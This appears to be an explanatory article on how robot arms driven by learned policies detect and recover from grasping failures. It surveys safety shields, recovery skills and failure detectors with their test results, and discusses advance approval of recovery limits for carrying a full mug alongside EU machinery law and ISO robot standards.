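In these tests, the filter received exact positions from the simulator. When the team added a typical error of 20 mm to the distances from the terminals, the share of hazardous runs with retreat rose from about 2% to between 8% and 9%. A 10 mm error in the size of the carried object raised it at least as much, to between 9% and 12%, because an object larger than the size given to the filter is closer to everything around it than the filter calculates.

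The filter chose the retreat direction based only on distance from the battery terminals, so it could have backed the object into a shelf. A kitchen robot would also need to check the space behind it.

### A short retreat with a limit

Few robots outside a simulator have exact measurements of everything around them. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a policy that predicts what the cameras will see if the robot carries out a proposed action chunk. A small network, Safe-Guard, combines this prediction with the current images and the planned movements to estimate the risk of an accident, such as a collision or a dropped object. If the risk is too high, the robot discards the chunk and backs off.

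The retreat has at most 16 commands, each of which can change a joint's target by up to 0.02 radians (about 1.1 degrees), so one retreat can move a joint's target by at most about 18 degrees. In simulation, the gripper keeps its hold while the arm moves back towards the start of the last chunk that passed the check. The policy then generates a new chunk from a new observation. The robot stops after three rejections in a row.

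In 400 simulated trials, Safe-Guard reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. A smaller set of trials tested whether frequent retreats alone would have had the same effect:

| Hazardous trials | Tidy scenes | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Retreats at random moments, as often as with Safe-Guard | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Safe-Guard | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| A detector that makes no mistakes | 2.5% | 3.8% |

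Retreating at random helped little, so most of the benefit came from rejecting the right movements. Judging by the last row, better detection could remove more than half of the remaining hazards.

Shan and colleagues also staged three kinds of hazard on a physical arm. Safe-Guard cut the number of hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60, according to observers who didn't know which runs used it. It raised three false alarms in 60 runs without an obstacle. In ordinary tasks, the robot succeeded in 74.0% of trials with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it.

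### Handing over to a recovery skill

Backing away can prevent an accident, but a robot that has already dropped a carrot needs to do something else to pick it up. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used separate software for prevention and recovery. A shield checks the VLA's movements before the robot makes them, and a recovery skill takes over after a failure.

Safety training alone had a limited effect in Wang and colleagues' tests of the shield. A version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained further on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of 900 simulated episodes, compared with 71.1% for the original π0.5.

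The shield predicts how close the gripper and any carried object will come to obstacles. The robot carries out only the movements before the first one that would bring them too close. If the first movement fails the check, the arm retreats a short distance up and away from the obstacle. The table shows the shield's effect on the safety-trained policy, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

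| | Completed the task safely | Broke a constraint | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 25.3% | 52.6% | 22.1% |
| With the shield | 25.6% | 6.1% | 68.3% |

The shield mainly replaced violations with unfinished tasks, so a count of completed tasks alone would show almost no benefit. An unfinished task is usually better than a violation, provided that the robot can wait safely for someone to help. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* accepts an unfinished delivery if it ends stably and harmlessly, and calls this outcome safe noncompletion.

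The recovery skill starts when a model monitoring the camera images flags a failure. The software suspends the VLA, moves the arm to a position with a view of the scene and finds the object again. The robot then grasps and lifts the object, and uses the width of the gripper's opening to check that it is holding something. It carries the object near its destination, checks again and returns control to the VLA. If the recovery fails, the arm tries to return to an earlier pose and opens the gripper. That is sensible if the gripper is empty, but a false reading could make the robot drop a mug it was holding properly.

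Wang and colleagues first tested the skill by moving an object 12 cm after the robot had grasped it. The VLA alone completed 13% of 200 episodes, and the first version of the skill raised this to 29%. A language model then used some of the failures to revise the skill's settings and sequence of steps. After two rounds, the total reached 80%. But each round kept the robot's earlier successes and gave it another attempt at the episodes it had failed, so the 80% reflects extra attempts as well as a better skill.

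A fairer comparison comes from 770 trials that started in recorded failure scenes. With the same time limit, the VLA completed 32% and the VLA with the first version of the skill completed 50%. In tests on a physical robot, an operator moved the object to a different place. The VLA succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, the first version of the skill in 9, and a revised version with up to three attempts in 18. These recovery tests measured whether the robot completed the task, not what the arm touched or how hard it gripped during the repair.

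### Failures that set off no alarm

A robot can choose a response only after something has detected the problem. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) detects problems by running the policy twice on the same images, starting from different random numbers, and comparing the two proposed action chunks. If they differ by more than a set threshold at two consecutive decisions, the arm begins a recovery by making one small movement towards a position from a similar moment in a successful demonstration. The policy then resumes.

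The method raised the QwenPI policy's success rate from 80.2% to 84.6% on a large set of simulated tasks with disturbances. The signal appeared in 78–100% of QwenPI's failed runs, depending on the kind of disturbance, but also in 9–43% of its successful ones. The signal worked less well with SmolVLA on another set of tasks, where it appeared in only 24% of failed runs and 8% of successful ones.

Lowering the threshold to catch more failures can also lower the success rate. With noisy camera images, QwenPI succeeded 86.2% of the time without any recovery but only 79.5% of the time with recovery at its most sensitive setting, perhaps because the noise triggered corrections that the robot didn't need.

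Disagreement indicates that the policy is unsure, but a policy can also make the same mistake consistently. Chen and colleagues show several failures that triggered no recovery, including three that involved contact. In one, the robot knocked a bowl out of place while putting cream into it. In another, a bowl got caught against a drawer. In the third, the hand was at the wrong angle to pull a drawer open and got stuck. The two proposals remained similar in all three cases.

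The alarm can also come too late. In another run, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but recovery began only after the arm had moved on. Chen and colleagues state that their corrections don't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

A contact sensor would catch only some of these cases. In one part of the battery experiment, two-thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact. A monitor that responded only to contact interrupted 9.7% of movements without lowering the hazard rate, and it turned 17 successful runs into failures while rescuing two. Whether a sensor is useful depends on the hazard, so a robot that handles both batteries and bowls would need to measure distance as well as contact.

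General-purpose AI models aren't yet a substitute for a specialised detector. Shan and colleagues gave ten of them 300 questions about whether a proposed movement would cause an accident. The best model scored 73.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Safe-Guard, a specialised detector, averaged 94.2%.

### When to give up

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-6 Astra, which controls a two-armed robot under an unusually explicit rule against giving up. The model may give up only if there is concrete evidence that it can't finish safely, or if several substantially different attempts have failed in the same way and no safe, workable idea remains. Under its instructions, a single missed grasp, uncertainty or elapsed effort "is not sufficient". The model must also use what it has observed to change its next attempt. A trial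 ends after at most 100 decisions.

There is a good case for this kind of persistence, because one miss often does no harm and reveals something useful, such as how an object moves when pushed. GPT-6 Astra failed all nine trials of picking up cable ties, keys and a hex key when it had no record of its earlier actions, but succeeded in eight of nine when it had one. Over 12 tasks, it succeeded in 2 of 36 trials without this memory, 19 with it, and 23 when it also had a planner and stored lessons from earlier attempts. Zeng and colleagues tested the effects of the planner and the lessons, but not of the rule about giving up.

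Stopping too readily also causes problems. A robot that calls someone after every miss would save that person little work, and people may begin to ignore its calls. Stopping can also leave a danger in place.

But the rule treats a missed cable tie and a missed potato chip the same way. In one of the tasks, the robot had to lift a chip without breaking it, and it succeeded in one of three trials. If a chip breaks on the first attempt, the robot can't succeed on the second. The instruction to continue only with safe strategies helps only if the model recognises the danger, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the 300 questions suggests that it often won't. And when misses have a lasting cause, further attempts add risk and are unlikely to succeed.

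Some tasks limit how many times a robot can try an action. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tests, the robot had to find the drawer that contained stickers and could open each drawer only once. It succeeded in two of three trials. The limit applied only to opening drawers, so the robot could still look again or adjust its grip.

Most limits are simple counts. WAtcher stops after three rejected chunks, CarryOn's revised skill allows three attempts, and Recova's repair policy gets one. None of these limits depends on what the robot is holding, although a third attempt is much riskier with a full mug than with a sponge.

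A more sensible limit would compare what the next attempt could gain with what it could damage:

> try again if chance of success × benefit of finishing > chance of harm × cost of harm

If the next attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 2% chance of harm, it is worth making if the harm would be less than 15 times as large as the benefit of finishing. After three identical misses, the chance of success might be only 5%, which would lower that limit to 2.5 times the benefit. A robot could keep trying to pick up a sponge in either case, but a risk of scalding someone would rule out both attempts. The benefit should include removing any danger, such as a pan left on the heat. If a person could finish the job more safely, the robot should ask for help even when this calculation favours another attempt.

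The chance that another attempt will succeed depends on why the last one failed and whether the next one will be different. A robot has reason to try again if it has a new camera view or will use a different grip, but not if it would only repeat the same movement. Developers can also measure how often late attempts work. In Xu and colleagues' grasping tests with new objects, only 3–5% of successes came on the fourth attempt or later, so a limit of three attempts would have lost few successes.

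The chance of harm depends on the state of the object, who is nearby and whether the robot can still stop safely. These can change between attempts, so the robot should estimate the chance of harm again before each one. For example, if a child comes into the kitchen after the robot's second failed attempt, that may be reason enough to put down the mug it is holding.

The severity of possible harm is the hardest of these quantities for a robot to judge. A camera may show that a bottle is open, but not whether it contains water or bleach, or whether the vase beside it is an heirloom. The robot can't consider such facts when deciding whether to try again unless someone provides them before it starts.

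## Can a person approve recoveries in advance?

When a person approves a robot's plan, they can also tell it facts, such as that a mug is full or a vase is an heirloom. They can also set recovery limits, which bound what the robot may do after a failure. How much they need to add depends on what the approval already covers. It could cover any recovery that reaches the subgoal, only recoveries within stated limits, or only plain repeats of the failed action, with a new decision for everything else. No published study seems to compare these options, so the case for each rests on argument, although some measurements of robots and their supervisors are relevant.

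### Accepting any recovery that reaches the subgoal

On the broadest view, a person who approves a subgoal accepts a result and leaves the method to the robot, so it never has to interrupt them to ask whether it can reach for a sponge a second time. Similarly, someone who asks a colleague to put a mug on a shelf doesn't say how to lift it.

A colleague knows that coffee scalds and that other people's vases matter, but robots don't reliably act on such knowledge, as the many unsafe successes in simulation show. An approval that covers every route to the shelf also covers the route that breaks the vase. Changing it to "any reasonable recovery" would help only if someone defined "reasonable" in a form that the robot or a monitor could check, which amounts to setting limits.

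A defender of the broad view could reply that the approver can watch and step in, but that is demanding work. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a supervisor who decides when to intervene has to monitor the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next. The paper is about surgical robots, but the point applies to household robots too.

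### What supervisors notice

People may not trust a robot less after a rough recovery if it ends well. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Participants bet $2 on the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to +5 (sure of the robot).

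| What the first video showed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot pushed the bottle and never picked it up | −3.4 |
| The same failure, then a success | +0.2 |
| A success with no failure | +1.3 |

Violette and colleagues conclude that a success has the same effect whether or not a failure comes first. Their data also fit a moderate difference, because each group had only about 30 people and the 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is about as large as its standard error. In another video, the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, and 42% of its viewers thought the robot had succeeded. A person secretly steered the arm in all the videos, and participants predicted whether it would succeed, not how it would recover.

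Supervisors also tend to wait for obvious trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of a robot exploring an area, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or making no progress. One participant deliberately gave the robot time to solve the problem before intervening. But a robot pressing a mug hard against a wall is still moving and seems to be making progress.

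In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, willingness to let the robot try again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. The study recommends error thresholds at which a robot asks for confirmation or switches to a safer fallback. Asking may not reduce the user's trust. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) fitted a model to the behaviour of people who supervised a mobile robot arm while doing a second task. Requests for help could raise their trust, whereas having to interrupt the robot lowered it.

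None of this shows whether people can foresee an unscripted recovery. *RFM-HRI* (2026) is a dataset of people's reactions to failures by a medical robot that operators controlled behind the scenes. It leaves fully autonomous recovery and long-term trust to future work.

### Asking about everything except a repeat

If people can't foresee recoveries and don't reliably catch them, the robot could ask before each one. Under the strictest position, it could act without asking only when repeating the same motion, because anyone who approved the first reach could expect a second.

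The number of questions would depend on how often the robot misses. In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests with new objects, the policy designed for a real robot failed to lift the object on its first attempt in about 29% of runs. At that rate, a robot that moved 100 objects a day would need about 29 recoveries. If half of them involved a different grip or direction, it would ask 14 or 15 questions a day, mostly about harmless things. After approving a dozen recoveries with sponges and spoons, a person may not look closely at a question about a full mug.

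Answers also take time. In Liu and colleagues' Recova system, the robot stays still after a repair while an AI model checks whether the scene is ready, which takes a median of 5.5 seconds. A person in another room would need longer. Waiting is fine while the mug stands on the counter, but if the mug is slipping out of the gripper, a robot that needs permission for every new movement couldn't put it down in time.

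A supervisor's intervention can itself cause failures. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI supervisor monitored a policy from Xiaomi and could take control. The supervised robot failed 11 tasks that the policy had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three, its corrective grasp missed and the software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. The supervisor also told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, which may have been a false alarm. This count leaves out any tasks that the robot completed only with supervision, so it doesn't show whether supervision helped overall. A human supervisor might also make different mistakes.

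*RESCUE* (2026) judges an alarm by whether acting on it lowers the expected cost of a completed task, given how often the robot fails and what each intervention costs. An advance approval could use the same standard to decide when the robot should ask a person a question. But a robot can also ask too little. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, while withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

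The exemption for repeats also covers the wrong actions. The robot could make an identical reach towards the mug without asking, even while somebody's hand is on it, or a fifth identical grab at a wet handle. Yet it would have to ask before turning its wrist slightly to pick up a sponge.

### Writing limits for the mug

A person can make recovery limits as loose or as strict as the object requires. They could allow any recovery when the robot is handling a sponge, but little more than retrying the same action when it is handling an open bottle of bleach. This flexibility is the main argument for limits, and SafeVLA-Bench's list of forces, tilts and displacements is a useful model for writing them.

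The table shows a possible approval for moving the full mug to the shelf beside the vase. The limits are invented, and the last two columns are judgements based on how current robots work and have performed in tests.

| Item | Approved limit | Can present sensors check it? | Will a learned policy obey it without an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects touched | Mug, counter and shelf, but not the wall or vase | Partly. Force readings can reveal a contact, and cameras can often show with what, unless the hand blocks the view. | No. Policies have repeatedly hit objects in their way. |
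| Area | Above the counter and shelf, at least 5 cm from the vase | Yes for the hand, using the joint angles. The positions of the mug and vase are camera estimates. | Not reliably |
| Greatest force | 20 newtons, for each finger's grip and for any push | Yes, with force sensors in the wrist and fingers. Cheap arms can only estimate it from the motors. | No. Many policies output positions and leave the force to the controller. |
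| Greatest tilt while full | 10 degrees | Yes while the grip is firm, using the wrist angle. After a slip, the robot needs a clear camera view. | Not reliably, even if the demonstrators kept full mugs level |
| Attempts | Three, including the first | Yes, once somebody defines an attempt | No. A policy without memory can't count. |
| People nearby | No new attempt with anyone within 1 metre | Mostly. Scanners and depth cameras can detect people but have blind spots. | No. Training with people present reduces collisions but doesn't prevent them all. |
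| When a limit is reached | Put the mug down level, let go, back away and ask. If that isn't possible, hold still and call someone. | Partly. A falling load suggests that the counter is carrying the mug, but the spot may be wet or uneven. | No. The policy keeps producing movements, so other software has to take over. |

The force limit has to leave enough grip to lift the mug. A full mug weighing 650 grams pulls down with about 6.4 newtons. If two fingers hold it by friction alone, then

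> least force per finger = weight ÷ (2 × coefficient of friction)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 6.4 newtons, so a limit of 20 newtons allows about three times the force needed. SafeVLA-Bench's limit of 200 newtons would be ten times as high.

The approval should limit acceleration as well as tilt. At rest, the full mug in the earlier example spills at a tilt of about 14 degrees. Sideways acceleration also tilts the surface of the coffee, by an angle whose tangent is the acceleration divided by gravity. If the mug is already tilted 10 degrees, a sideways acceleration of only 0.7 metres per second squared uses up the remaining 4 degrees, even without sloshing.

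Some items depend on things that sensors don't measure directly. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact uncertain, and that a stronger touch signal doesn't directly specify the force. The person may have to state that the mug is full, because a camera at the wrong height won't show the coffee.

The last column is the least encouraging. Kim and colleagues find limited evidence for safety methods that shape the policy's own actions, and they describe uncertainty-triggered intervention as immature. Putting a limit into the instruction may not help either, since describing the specific hazard to the robots in SafeStage lowered their rate of safe success. A written approval therefore consists mostly of settings for the controller and monitor around the policy.

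Under this approval, the robot may reach for the handle again after missing it. If it starts to push the mug towards the wall, the monitor blocks the movement, and the robot puts down anything it is holding and asks the person. The person might then approve using the wall for this unforeseen recovery but keep the force limit. The robot may drag the mug past the vase only if the mug and the robot's hand can stay at least 5 cm from the vase.

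Limits cover only hazards that somebody thought of, and nothing in the table covers a wall socket that coffee could run into. As a backstop, the robot can apply the test for a new hazard and ask whenever a recovery would change something the person would probably care about, but a model has to guess what that is. Limits also take effort to set, and hardly anyone will fill in seven rows for every mug. Manufacturers would have to supply defaults for cases such as "full hot drink", so that people only needed to add the exceptions.

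### What the law requires

EU law will soon require a boundary of this general kind for some machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

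The regulation's definitions cover neither phrase, and both matter for recoveries. Pushing a mug against a wall is arguably part of the task if the manufacturer defines it as "put objects on shelves", but not if the definition lists the permitted contacts and omits that one. The disagreement about what an approval covers therefore depends on how broadly a manufacturer may define a task.

"Self-evolving" could mean that the machine keeps learning after its sale. A policy with fixed weights doesn't keep learning, although it can still respond to a new scene in a way nobody has seen. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the term to include trained models that no longer change, but that isn't an official interpretation. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the European Union describes machines that work on defined tasks yet can learn to perform new actions.

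Official guidance is still incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group endorsed the first chapters of the European Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. These chapters cover parts of the section on control systems, but not the rule about task and movement space, and the editors haven't yet agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

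Several other requirements in Annex III affect recoveries:

- A machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without human intervention only if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A policy that retries without ever stopping may fall outside this rule, but machines must not start unexpectedly either.
- Nothing that the machine is holding may fall, so cutting the power to a gripper can itself break the rules.
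- Manufacturers must minimise stress on operators, partly by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This counts against designs that rely on somebody watching for bad recoveries.
- Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate what it is going to do and why. A VLA that outputs only movements can't do this for a recovery without additional software.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that retrains itself between attempts, like the one built by Hao and colleagues, would have to satisfy this rule.

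The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026. High-risk AI in machinery will come mainly under the machinery rules instead of directly under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III that must apply by 2 August 2028. The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the amendment left the January 2027 date unchanged.

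The machinery rules may not cover a robot in a private kitchen. They exclude household appliances that come under the EU's law on low-voltage equipment, and it isn't obvious whether a robot arm is such an appliance. Annex III also defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, which includes a scald but usually not a broken vase.

ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the main standard for industrial robots, has a narrower scope. It covers workplaces that exclude the public, and the scope published by ANSI, the US standards body, leaves out consumer products and service robots. The standard has sections on risk assessment, speed limits, software limits on motion, distance from people, force and restarting, which correspond to several rows of the mug approval. But its table of contents has no heading for how far a carried object may tilt or how often a robot may retry.

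### Does a recovery seen in testing become foreseeable?

ISO 10218-1 covers hazards during intended use and during misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. For complete robot installations, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) refers to misuse that the integrator, the company that sets up the robot, can foresee. The European Union defines such misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour". Nobody is misusing a robot that pushes a mug against a wall while doing its normal job, so its maker can't dismiss the push as unforeseeable misuse.

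Under the machinery rules, manufacturers must also assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour. The official guidance doesn't yet settle whether this covers the push, but going by the wording, a maker can hardly claim that the push was unforeseeable if testers saw it before the robot went on sale. Even if the push was never an intended evolution, manufacturers still have a general duty to identify the hazards that a machine may generate, and the safety requirements apply in "foreseeable abnormal situations", which surely include a missed grasp.

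An observed recovery should also count as evidence that the robot may make similar movements. A robot that has pushed a mug against a wall can be expected to push a jar against a cupboard. Otherwise, the manufacturer could use each new object as an excuse for not anticipating the movement.

A recovery can be foreseeable even if no tester has seen it. Published studies describe pushes, drags and repeated grasps. A manufacturer also shouldn't benefit from testing too little. Even honest testing can miss rare behaviour. If the robot makes a certain push once in 1,000 rollouts on average, the chance that it never appears in 300 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. In a home where the robot does 100 tasks a day, the same push would occur about every ten days.

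Limits on force and area are safer than a list of approved recoveries because a controller can apply them to movements that no tester has seen. Manufacturers can still use testing to find out what to disclose. Under Annex III, they must first remove hazards or reduce risks by design, then add protective measures, and finally inform users about the remaining risks. Before a new owner approves "mug on shelf", a short video of the robot pinning a mug to a wall would show them some of what a technician learns in a month.
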